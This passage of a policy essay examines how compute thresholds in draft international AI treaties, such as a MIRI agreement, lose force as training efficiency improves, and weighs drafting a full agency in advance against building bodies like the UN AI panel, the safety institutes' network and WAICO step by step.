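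It also assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate for large and small training runs, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many new techniques help large runs much more than small ones. If so, progress would slow as the required run got smaller, and 2.6 years would be too short.

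Other considerations point to a shorter time. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model. The MIRI agreement lets people keep the models they already have, so a developer could distill a new model from one of them. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

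The example applies to a draft that nobody has adopted, such as the MIRI text, or to an agreement whose ban on efficiency research has failed. Over the sixteen months from August 2025 to December 2026, efficiency would have grown elevenfold at the sixfold annual rate and fourfold at the threefold rate. To be as strict as intended, the ban's threshold would now have to be somewhere between a tenth and a quarter of 10²⁴.

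### Frontier models below 10²⁶ operations

Thresholds in domestic law have the same problem. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier.

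According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, the company has recommended 10²⁵ instead. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

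The limit in MIRI's ban is a hundredth of California's threshold, so the ban would probably still cover these models. The disclosure matters more for finding secret projects. At the chip speed Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months, and intelligence services could find a cluster that large. After one more year of sixfold progress, about 1,700 chips could do the same job in the same time. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could reliably find a cluster of 1,000.

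backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest ones may have used more. Nesov's caution is fair. The disclosure also gives only an upper limit for one company's models in one year, so it cannot show how fast the requirement is falling.

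### How the MIRI agreement tries to keep up

The draft's main defence against going out of date is its ban on research into more efficient training. Without that ban, Scher and colleagues expect any tolerable inspection system to last only a few years, because ordinary consumer computers would eventually become powerful enough to train dangerous models.

The technical body's tests of supervised models could also show that a limit was out of date, but they might miss progress made in secret, since supervised developers are allowed to use only approved techniques. Either the United States or China could end the Director-General's emergency changes after 30 days by withholding consent. A conference would review the whole agreement every three years. In the worked example, the first review would take place about five months after the capability dropped below the lower threshold.

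Even a perfect updating procedure could not keep the agreement enforceable indefinitely. If the lower threshold fell sixfold each year, the largest cluster allowed to go unregistered would have to shrink at the same rate, from 16 chips to fewer than three after one year and less than half a chip after two. At the threefold rate, it would fall below one chip after three years. Inspectors would already struggle to find clusters of fewer than 100 chips, so governments could keep updating the limit long after it had become unenforceable.

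### Which parts age fastest

A statement of purpose goes out of date slowly. The IAEA has promoted nuclear energy and guarded against its military use since 1957. Voting rules can also last for decades, because they become outdated when power shifts between countries, and better algorithms do not directly cause such shifts. For example, MIRI's two-member council would look outdated if a third country caught up with the United States and China.

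Inspection methods go out of date sooner because they depend on how developers build and use AI. With 2025 methods, slow cables between chips let people run a model but not train one. A technique for training over slow connections would defeat that check, much as better separation technology threatened the 1946 plan to rely on denatured nuclear fuel. Some newer models also give better answers when they compute for longer. If that became the main source of progress, inspectors would need to monitor the use of models as well as their training, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder.

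Technical limits go out of date fastest. To stay equally strict, a compute threshold would have to halve about every five months at the sixfold rate, or about every eight months at the threefold rate. Lists of restricted research and approved techniques would also need frequent changes.

### Chatham House's three requirements

Chatham House sets three requirements for an agreement that governments could take "off the shelf" in a crisis. First, it should have a fixed core, agreed in advance, that sets out what the agreement covers and does, including its main obligations, how to carry them out and, in general terms, how to deal with violations. Second, it should have separate parts that governments can choose to fit the crisis and change later, for example through an amendment procedure. Third, governments should be ready to enforce it through existing national and international mechanisms,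 alone or alongside new ones.

The MIRI draft partly meets the first requirement. Its ban on superintelligence would mean the same after 2.6 years, whatever happened to the numbers. Scher and colleagues say they included the numbers to make the draft more concrete, and that they probably belong outside the main text. But the 10²⁴ threshold would still matter in an annex, because members may use force against unauthorised training above the limits, and an official who lowered it would widen the grounds for an attack. No government has yet agreed to any part of the core text, which would have to settle how far a technical change could widen those grounds.

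On the second requirement, the draft allows for amendment better than it lets governments choose which parts to adopt. Its technical limits are easier to change than its main articles, but its provisions depend on one another. If governments adopted the training limits without the research ban, the limits would weaken as rapidly as in the worked example. Governments could adopt a duty to report serious incidents on its own, and it would not weaken as training became more efficient unless it applied only to models above a compute threshold.

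The third requirement becomes harder to meet as the number of operations needed for a capability falls. No existing international body inspects AI data centres. National export-control offices and customs services can track large shipments of chips, and AI safety institutes can test models. These bodies could help enforce a limit that affected a few dozen large sites. Once a capability needed only 10²² operations, enforcement would mean looking for sixteen-chip clusters in offices and universities. National police would have to do most of this work, and other governments would have little way to check whether the police were doing it.

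### How the Montreal Protocol changes its limits

The Montreal Protocol has a working procedure for tightening limits without a new treaty. Expert panels assess the science, environmental effects, technology and costs at least every four years. A government can then propose an adjustment to the timetable for a chemical the protocol already controls, but it must do so at least six months before the members meet. The members try to reach consensus, and if they fail, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. The change normally takes effect six months after formal notification and binds every member without further ratification.

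Members used this procedure early. The 1987 text required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. An adjustment in 1990 changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 brought the date forward to 1996. Adding a new group of chemicals, as the Kigali Amendment did with HFCs, requires a full amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

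For AI, the treaty's most useful feature is that members can change an existing limit quickly, while each government must accept for itself any extension to something new. Even the quick procedure would be much too slow for AI, because six months' notice and a six-month wait add up to a year, in which the number of operations needed for a given capability could fall sixfold. The delay mattered less for CFCs, because a ton of them did not become more harmful each year. The voting rule would also be hard to copy, because it gives no country a veto, and the United States and China would probably insist on one.

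Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an easier procedure for technical changes than for amendments. Even the easier procedure can be slow. After an attack with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, members agreed in November 2019 to add these agents to the convention's lists, and the change took effect in June 2020.

### What each remedy costs

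Drafters can combine four ways of keeping a limit current.

| Remedy | Effect in the worked example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Technical annex | None until somebody changes the number | Governments sign without knowing how strict the limits will become |
| Updating by a technical body | Can match a limit that must halve every five months | Officials gain power over a major industry, or a veto stops them from acting |
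| Scheduled review | After three years, the limit is about 216 times too loose | Slow, and members may reopen other disputes |
| Trigger based on observed capability | Better algorithms do not weaken it | Tests may come too late, and developers may game them |

The veto does the most damage to updates by a technical body. The If Anyone Builds It draft reduces the problem by allowing 24 hours to reach consensus on an urgent change, after which its council decides by majority vote. Alternatively, the threshold could fall automatically each year unless the council agreed to stop it. A government could then no longer get looser limits by blocking a decision. But the drafters would have to choose the rate, and with estimates of improvement ranging from none to fiftyfold, they could easily ban harmless work or permit dangerous work.

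Triggers based on capability avoid that choice. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one shared measure. A limit on perplexity would apply no matter how few operations a developer used. Kaplan objects that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Companies could therefore stay within the limit and put more effort into that stage.

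Benchmark scores cover both stages, but they are a noisy basis for an automatic rule. In simulations, the method used by Ho and colleagues usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which progress had not sped up. The method may be reliable enough for calling an emergency meeting of the technical body, but a false alarm that automatically lowered a training limit could stop lawful projects in every member country.

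A draft may go unused for years before a crisis, so the easiest precaution is to leave the number blank and specify who will set it, from what evidence, and within how many days of signature. Negotiators would have to argue about the number during the crisis, when they have the least time, but they would be using current evidence.

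## Is it better to draft an agency now or to build institutions step by step?

A draft written years before a crisis needs regular revision, and that work is wasted if no government uses the draft. Its drafters could instead spend their time on small institutions that start working now. The two strategies compete for money and attention, but they also complement each other, because governments are more likely to use a prepared text if they already have somewhere to negotiate it.

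In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026) writes that major change in the world's institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, and the United Nations followed the Second. Yet in July 2026 Chesterman and Hall urged governments not to wait for a crisis. They think it is almost always cheaper to build safeguards before a disaster than to repair the damage afterwards, and that public concern about AI could fade before anyone uses it. The two positions are compatible if governments can create only a modest agency without a crisis, since Chesterman and Hall describe a modest agency.

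### The case for drafting now

The argument for drafting an agency now rests on four claims: crises create only brief opportunities to set up institutions, drafting is slow, early texts shape the negotiations, and writing a draft takes few resources.

Governments lose interest quickly, as the slow talks on the Pandemic Agreement showed. A text that is ready when a crisis begins could avoid much of that delay, but only if it suits the crisis. The MIRI agreement, for example, would be of little use after a biological attack by people using a model that anyone can already download. Drafters can hedge by writing several short texts instead of one charter, such as texts on warning other countries, admitting investigators and suspending a model, though someone then has to keep them all current.

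The evidence that drafting is slow is weaker. The Acheson–Lilienthal report took seven weeks, and the drafts of the two Chernobyl conventions took under four. Governments usually need much longer to agree on a text than to write it, and an outside draft does not start that process until officials begin to discuss it. Early work saves the most time on technical questions that need testing. For instance, before SARS made the matter urgent, the WHO's trials had shown that reporting by syndrome worked badly. An untested method for inspecting data centres could also fail, and it would be better to find out before an emergency.

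There is good evidence from Bretton Woods and from studies of copied trade agreements that early texts shape bargaining. But the influential texts came from a government with power over the outcome or from treaties that governments had already signed. An outside draft may never find a powerful sponsor, as happened with the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention. Drafters who consult officials while they write can improve their chances and learn early what a ministry would refuse.

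A draft costs little, since a handful of people can write one in a few months, but it could do political harm. A detailed text lets governments see exactly what they would give up, and opponents can single out its most alarming clause. Opponents of the MIRI agreement, for example, would probably choose the article that permits military attacks on data centres. A sponsor can also commit publicly to a clause and then find it hard to drop, as Baruch did with the veto.

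It is difficult to measure how much an early text hardens opposition, because some governments would have refused anyway. Leaving out details does not prevent opposition. President Trump rejected international governance of AI the day after an appeal that named no members, voting rules or powers. Drafters can lower the risk by showing a text to officials privately before publishing it, although this limits who can comment. Britain and the United States did this with the Keynes and White plans.

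### The case for building first

A working institution has trained staff, a regular place for rival governments to meet, and members with some experience of one another's behaviour. These take years to develop, so they cannot be created in the weeks after a disaster. After Chernobyl, the IAEA could probably have managed without its guidelines, but governments needed an institution to convene them.

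An institution can also be useful when there is no crisis, whereas a draft benefits nobody until a government takes it up. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security arrangements and finds that the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) both help their members with peaceful uses of the technology they inspect. This gives governments a reason to join and stay. An existing institution can also serve as a model for later ones, as the IAEA did for the founders of the OPCW.

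One danger is that a weak body may take the place of a stronger one that is needed. The Biological Weapons Convention has had no inspectors since it took effect in 1975. Wasil and colleagues point out that the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme while party to the convention, until defectors exposed it. The convention may have reduced the pressure to build something better, though governments might not have accepted anything stronger.

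Other weak or provisional bodies, such as the IAEA and the GATT, became much more important than their founders planned. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, both had a practical job from the start and staff to do it. That suggests an AI body with a narrow task and its own staff would have better prospects than one that only holds meetings, but this is a guess from three cases.

In *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp considered a closely related question, whether one central organisation or several separate ones should govern AI. Drawing on the history of environmental, trade and security agreements, they argued that a central body would have more political power and avoid duplicated work. But it could also be slow to act and hard to change, and strict rules tend to keep countries from joining. They concluded that a well-designed central body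 could be beneficial, but that locking in an inadequate one might be worse than staying fragmented.

Their choice between one central body and several separate ones differs somewhat from the choice between drafting an agency now and building step by step, because a central body can start small and a crisis can produce several separate bodies. Their warning about lock-in still applies most directly to the founding-moment strategy. Governments that adopt a complete charter in a hurry have little chance to discover its faults first, and multilateral treaties are hard to amend.

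### What governments have built so far

By late 2026 governments had created four bodies or regular meetings that an incremental strategy could build on.

| | Who belongs | Main work | Powers over governments or companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, serving as individuals | Assessing the evidence on AI | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to every UN member; companies and civil society take part | Political discussion, in two-day sessions | None |
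| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch in 2024, without China | Shared methods for testing models | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members by November 2026, without the United States | Training, access to technology, common standards | No inspections or limits on AI development |

World leaders agreed to create both UN bodies in September 2024, and the UN General Assembly set their terms of reference the following August in resolution 79/325 (2025). *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where the panel released a preliminary report. At the meeting, Secretary-General Guterres announced a pledge on child safety and a global fund for AI, among other initiatives. He is about to leave office,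 so his successor will largely decide what becomes of these initiatives.

The panel has already been somewhat useful, because its account of the Hugging Face hack was available when the Security Council met in September. The Dialogue has achieved less so far. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) reports that the Dialogue's first co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, produced an 18-page summary in which protecting children stood out as a recurring theme. The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, when the new co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on priority areas. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, notes that neither UN body can make binding rules and that the UN is not discussing an AI treaty.

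The timetable supports the objection that institutions develop more slowly than AI. Nearly 22 months passed between the leaders' decision and the Dialogue's first two-day session. Ho and colleagues estimated that the number of computing operations needed for a given AI capability falls sixfold each year. At that rate, it would have fallen about 25-fold between the decision and the session.

The network of safety institutes grew out of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit and has been less stable politically. Chesterman recalls that within two years Britain and the United States had renamed their institutes, and the next summits had moved away from safety. Many people who attended the 2025 meeting compared it to a trade show. The network still exists, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Chesterman and Hall report that its members are developing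 shared approaches to testing. It has no authority over companies, but it has people who know how to evaluate a frontier model, whom the MIRI agreement would need on its first day.

China's project moved fastest. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an article by SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards, lists 37 members by August. The list includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States, Britain, India, Japan or any EU country.

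According to the latest available information, WAICO does not yet legally exist. Its agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Four days later, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) confirmed that China was the first founding member to ratify, out of 38 by then.

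According to Magliveras's article-by-article account of the agreement, WAICO will deal only with civilian AI. It is meant to train people, encourage open-source development, align national strategies and technical standards, and match members that need AI with members that can supply it. A Council of all members will decide by consensus if it can, and otherwise by two-thirds of those present and voting. A quorum is two-thirds of the members, so if all 38 ratified, 26 would make a quorum and 18 votes could carry a decision. Members will pay according to the scale used by the Universal Postal Union, and companies may also contribute if the Council approves.

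WAICO is a partial exception to the rule that new institutions need a crisis, because governments went from a public proposal to a signed agreement in a year with no crisis to prompt them. But it had a powerful sponsor, it offers poorer countries technology and training, and it requires very little in return. Governments would not have agreed so easily to a body with the right to inspect Chinese data centres.

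More worryingly, WAICO may make a joint agency harder to create. Before WAICO existed, Villalobos and Maas warned in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that AI governance could split into two groups, with the United States and its allies focusing on model safety and a China-led coalition emphasising sharing the benefits of AI. The safety institutes and WAICO now look rather like those two groups. In a crisis, each great power might insist on its preferred forum.

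The groups have some links. Kenya was a founding member of the network and signed the WAICO agreement, and one of WAICO's functions is to promote convergence with the UN's work. Cihon, Maas and Kemp recommended watching whether fragmented institutions organise themselves or prove inadequate. As of 2026 it is too early to tell, although a joint testing exercise between the network and WAICO members would be a good sign that they are organising themselves.

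### A simple model of the choice

A small calculation can show how the strategies interact. It is an illustration, and all of the numbers are invented. Suppose that for a draft to be of any use, a crisis window has to open, the draft has to fit the crisis, and a capable sponsor has to take it up:

chance of use = window × fit × sponsor

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a window opens in the next ten years. If it does, there is a 40% chance that the draft fits, and if it fits, a 30% chance that it finds a sponsor. The chance that governments use the draft is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6%.

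An existing institution could raise the last two numbers. Its staff could improve the draft's fit by revising it as technology changed and adapting it to the crisis. A sponsor would be more likely because the members would already know the text and the director could put it on the agenda. But an institution that one great power distrusts might improve the fit and still deter the sponsor that matters most.

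| | Window | Fit | Sponsor | Chance of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft alone | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 6% |
| Draft with a trusted institution | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 15% |
| Draft with an institution that a great power distrusts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5% |

On these numbers, a trusted institution makes the draft two and a half times as likely to be useful, while a distrusted one makes it slightly less likely to be useful than before. The value of building an institution therefore depends heavily on who joins. A small body that includes both the United States and China could be more valuable than a larger one with only one of them.

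The comparison also depends on what governments adopt. An institution accustomed to consensus may steer its members towards a weaker agreement than the original draft. Because 6 is 40% of 15, the trusted institution is the better choice if the agreement it leads to is worth more than 40% as much as the full agency. Any everyday benefits from the institution lower that threshold, and the greater cost of building it raises the threshold.

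Timing favours the draft, because a few people can finish a text within months, while a trusted institution may take years to build and the opportunity could come first. If there is an even chance that the institution will be ready in time, the overall chance of use falls from 15% to 10.5%, the average of 15% if it is ready and 6% if it is not. If a crisis seems likely next year, nearly all the benefit comes from the draft and from bodies that already exist.

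A draft could also be used without having been needed, because government lawyers might have written something just as good in time. Suppose the chance that no one else could have done so is 0.8 without an institution and 0.4 with one, since its own staff could write quickly. The draft then makes a difference in 4.8% of cases without the institution and 6% with it. Under these assumptions, building an institution doesn't make early drafting redundant.

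The model is most useful for deciding where to put extra effort. Drafters have almost no control over whether a crisis happens, and a more polished charter might raise the fit a little. The chance of finding a sponsor is the lowest of the three, and doubling it would double the result. An outside group with a reasonable text would therefore probably gain more from spending six months with foreign ministries than from adding another annex.

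Building institutions step by step is better if the crisis is probably some years away, if nobody can predict its form, or if governments need to learn how to inspect AI before they can agree on rules. A full draft is better if governments may soon have a political opportunity to adopt it and the text deals with a problem they already recognise. Neither set of conditions holds for all of AI governance. Incident reporting is now closer to the conditions that favour a full draft, while limits on training are closer to those that favour building step by step.

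### Who gets to draft?

Both strategies can leave most of the world out. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN count in which only the G7 members belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred countries belonged to none. The outside drafts would do little to change this. Two governments would control the MIRI agreement, and Forethought's project would have nine founders, none in Africa or Latin America. Other countries could join, but mainly on terms that others had written.

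Excluding countries also creates practical problems. Villalobos and Maas give the example of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which the Council of Europe drew up in 2001. Brazil stayed out until 2022 and India never signed, partly because neither had helped negotiate it. An AI agreement that India rejected for the same reason would leave a large technology industry outside its rules.

An emergency makes the problem worse. Frightened governments may sign a text that their officials have barely read, and legislatures may approve it without a proper debate. The Security Council's 2001 resolution on terrorist financing bound even countries that had never ratified the treaty it drew on. They had accepted the Council's authority when they joined the UN, but had not agreed to those particular rules. If the Council did the same for AI, the United States and China could each veto anything they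 disliked, so the rules would mostly burden countries that don't build frontier models.

Supporters of early drafting can reply that far more people can take part in open work before a crisis than in a negotiation during one. A small foreign ministry can study a text for a year, consult its own experts and propose changes, which it could not do in a four-week emergency session. In the year before Bretton Woods, experts from more than 30 countries discussed the plans for the IMF, although Britain and the United States still settled the main points.

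This is a good reply, but it defends open drafting, and so far small groups in a few rich countries have done most of the drafting on AI. To make the process open, drafters would have to do more than publish a text online. They would have to invite governments that have no AI companies, pay for some of their experts to attend, and be willing to change important clauses. The UN Dialogue could host some of this work. According to the Center on International Cooperation, its main advantage is that all countries take part on formally equal terms, though such broad participation makes agreement harder.

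Building institutions step by step is not necessarily fairer. The safety institutes' network began with a selected group. WAICO is open to any country, and Guterres said at its launch that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). But Magliveras describes WAICO as a project that China alone devised and has so far carried out, and Caixin Global (2026) notes that it operates outside the UN system. Its members will have votes on the Council, which is more than the MIRI agreement offers, but they had less influence over the founding text.

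The IAEA's board is a possible model for a compromise on votes. Wasil and colleagues explain that it reserves 13 of its 35 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, while all the agency's members elect the other 22, taking regional balance into account. An AI agency could divide its seats in a similar way, although the United States and China might not accept majority decisions.

Drafters could also have emergency powers lapse after two years unless national legislatures approve them. Governments might keep extending the powers, since provisional arrangements such as the GATT can last for decades. Still, a fixed date would force governments to ask legislatures for consent at least once.

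Even a process that included every government could leave out the companies that hold much of the power over AI. Chesterman argues that a few private companies decide what to build, how fast, and when to release it. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments committed to making their laws on digital technology comply with international law, but only called on companies to respect human rights. An agency would need the companies' home governments to turn its rules into national law, and most frontier models are developed by companies based in the United States.

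### A framework convention with later protocols

A framework convention is a treaty that sets general goals and duties and leaves the details to later agreements, called protocols. It usually creates a regular conference of its members and a small secretariat to keep negotiations going. It therefore combines early drafting with step-by-step building, because governments would create a forum before a crisis and could add stronger rules when a political opportunity arose.

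The ozone agreements are the best example of the step-by-step approach working. Governments signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, two months before British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. The convention required little beyond research and cooperation, but it gave governments a place to negotiate, and they adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The protocol entered into force only four months after the convention did.

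Other framework conventions have been much slower. Villalobos and Maas calculate that the Kyoto Protocol entered into force 11 years after the climate convention it belongs to, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after. The two main protocols to the Convention on Biological Diversity took 10 and 21 years. Delays this long would be hard to accept for AI. Governments often need a framework convention because they are deadlocked, which helps explain why they struggle with the protocols too. A convention can also become what political scientists call an "empty institution", which holds meetings but has hardly any effect.

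Villalobos and Maas still think a framework convention may be the most workable option, because it could keep the rival groups within one system. They recommend a hybrid, in which the main treaty would contain specific duties and ways to check compliance wherever governments already agree, and leave disputed matters to protocols. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste, for example, set detailed rules on shipping waste across borders but left until later who pays for damage.

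They would also list the protocols in the treaty, oblige members to negotiate them, and perhaps set deadlines. Countries that complied could get better access to one another's markets or to the benefits of AI. These additions address some of the usual faults, but a deadline can only make governments negotiate, not agree. Market access would also be a weak incentive for the United States and China, which already have the largest markets and the most advanced AI.

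The Council of Europe opened a Framework Convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024, but despite its name, it does not quite follow this design. Villalobos and Maas object that it makes exceptions for private companies, national security and defence, and that countries outside the original group can join only with the unanimous consent of its members. They want a separate treaty open to all countries.

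Their list of areas where governments agree seems too hopeful in suggesting that a treaty could ban highly advanced systems that plan over long periods or might be misaligned (pursuing goals their developers did not intend). Nothing in the events of September 2026 suggests that the United States would accept such a ban. A duty to report serious incidents is a more realistic choice for the specific part of a hybrid treaty, since both the United States and China have already accepted a limited form of it.

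Later protocols could then cover inspections and limits on training, and outside drafters could prepare them in advance. They would be writing for a conference that already had members, rules of procedure and a secretariat, so they could leave out most of the institutional clauses that the MIRI agreement lacks. The secretariat could circulate each draft for comment and test its inspection methods. If no crisis came, the members would still have a working system for warning one another about AI incidents.
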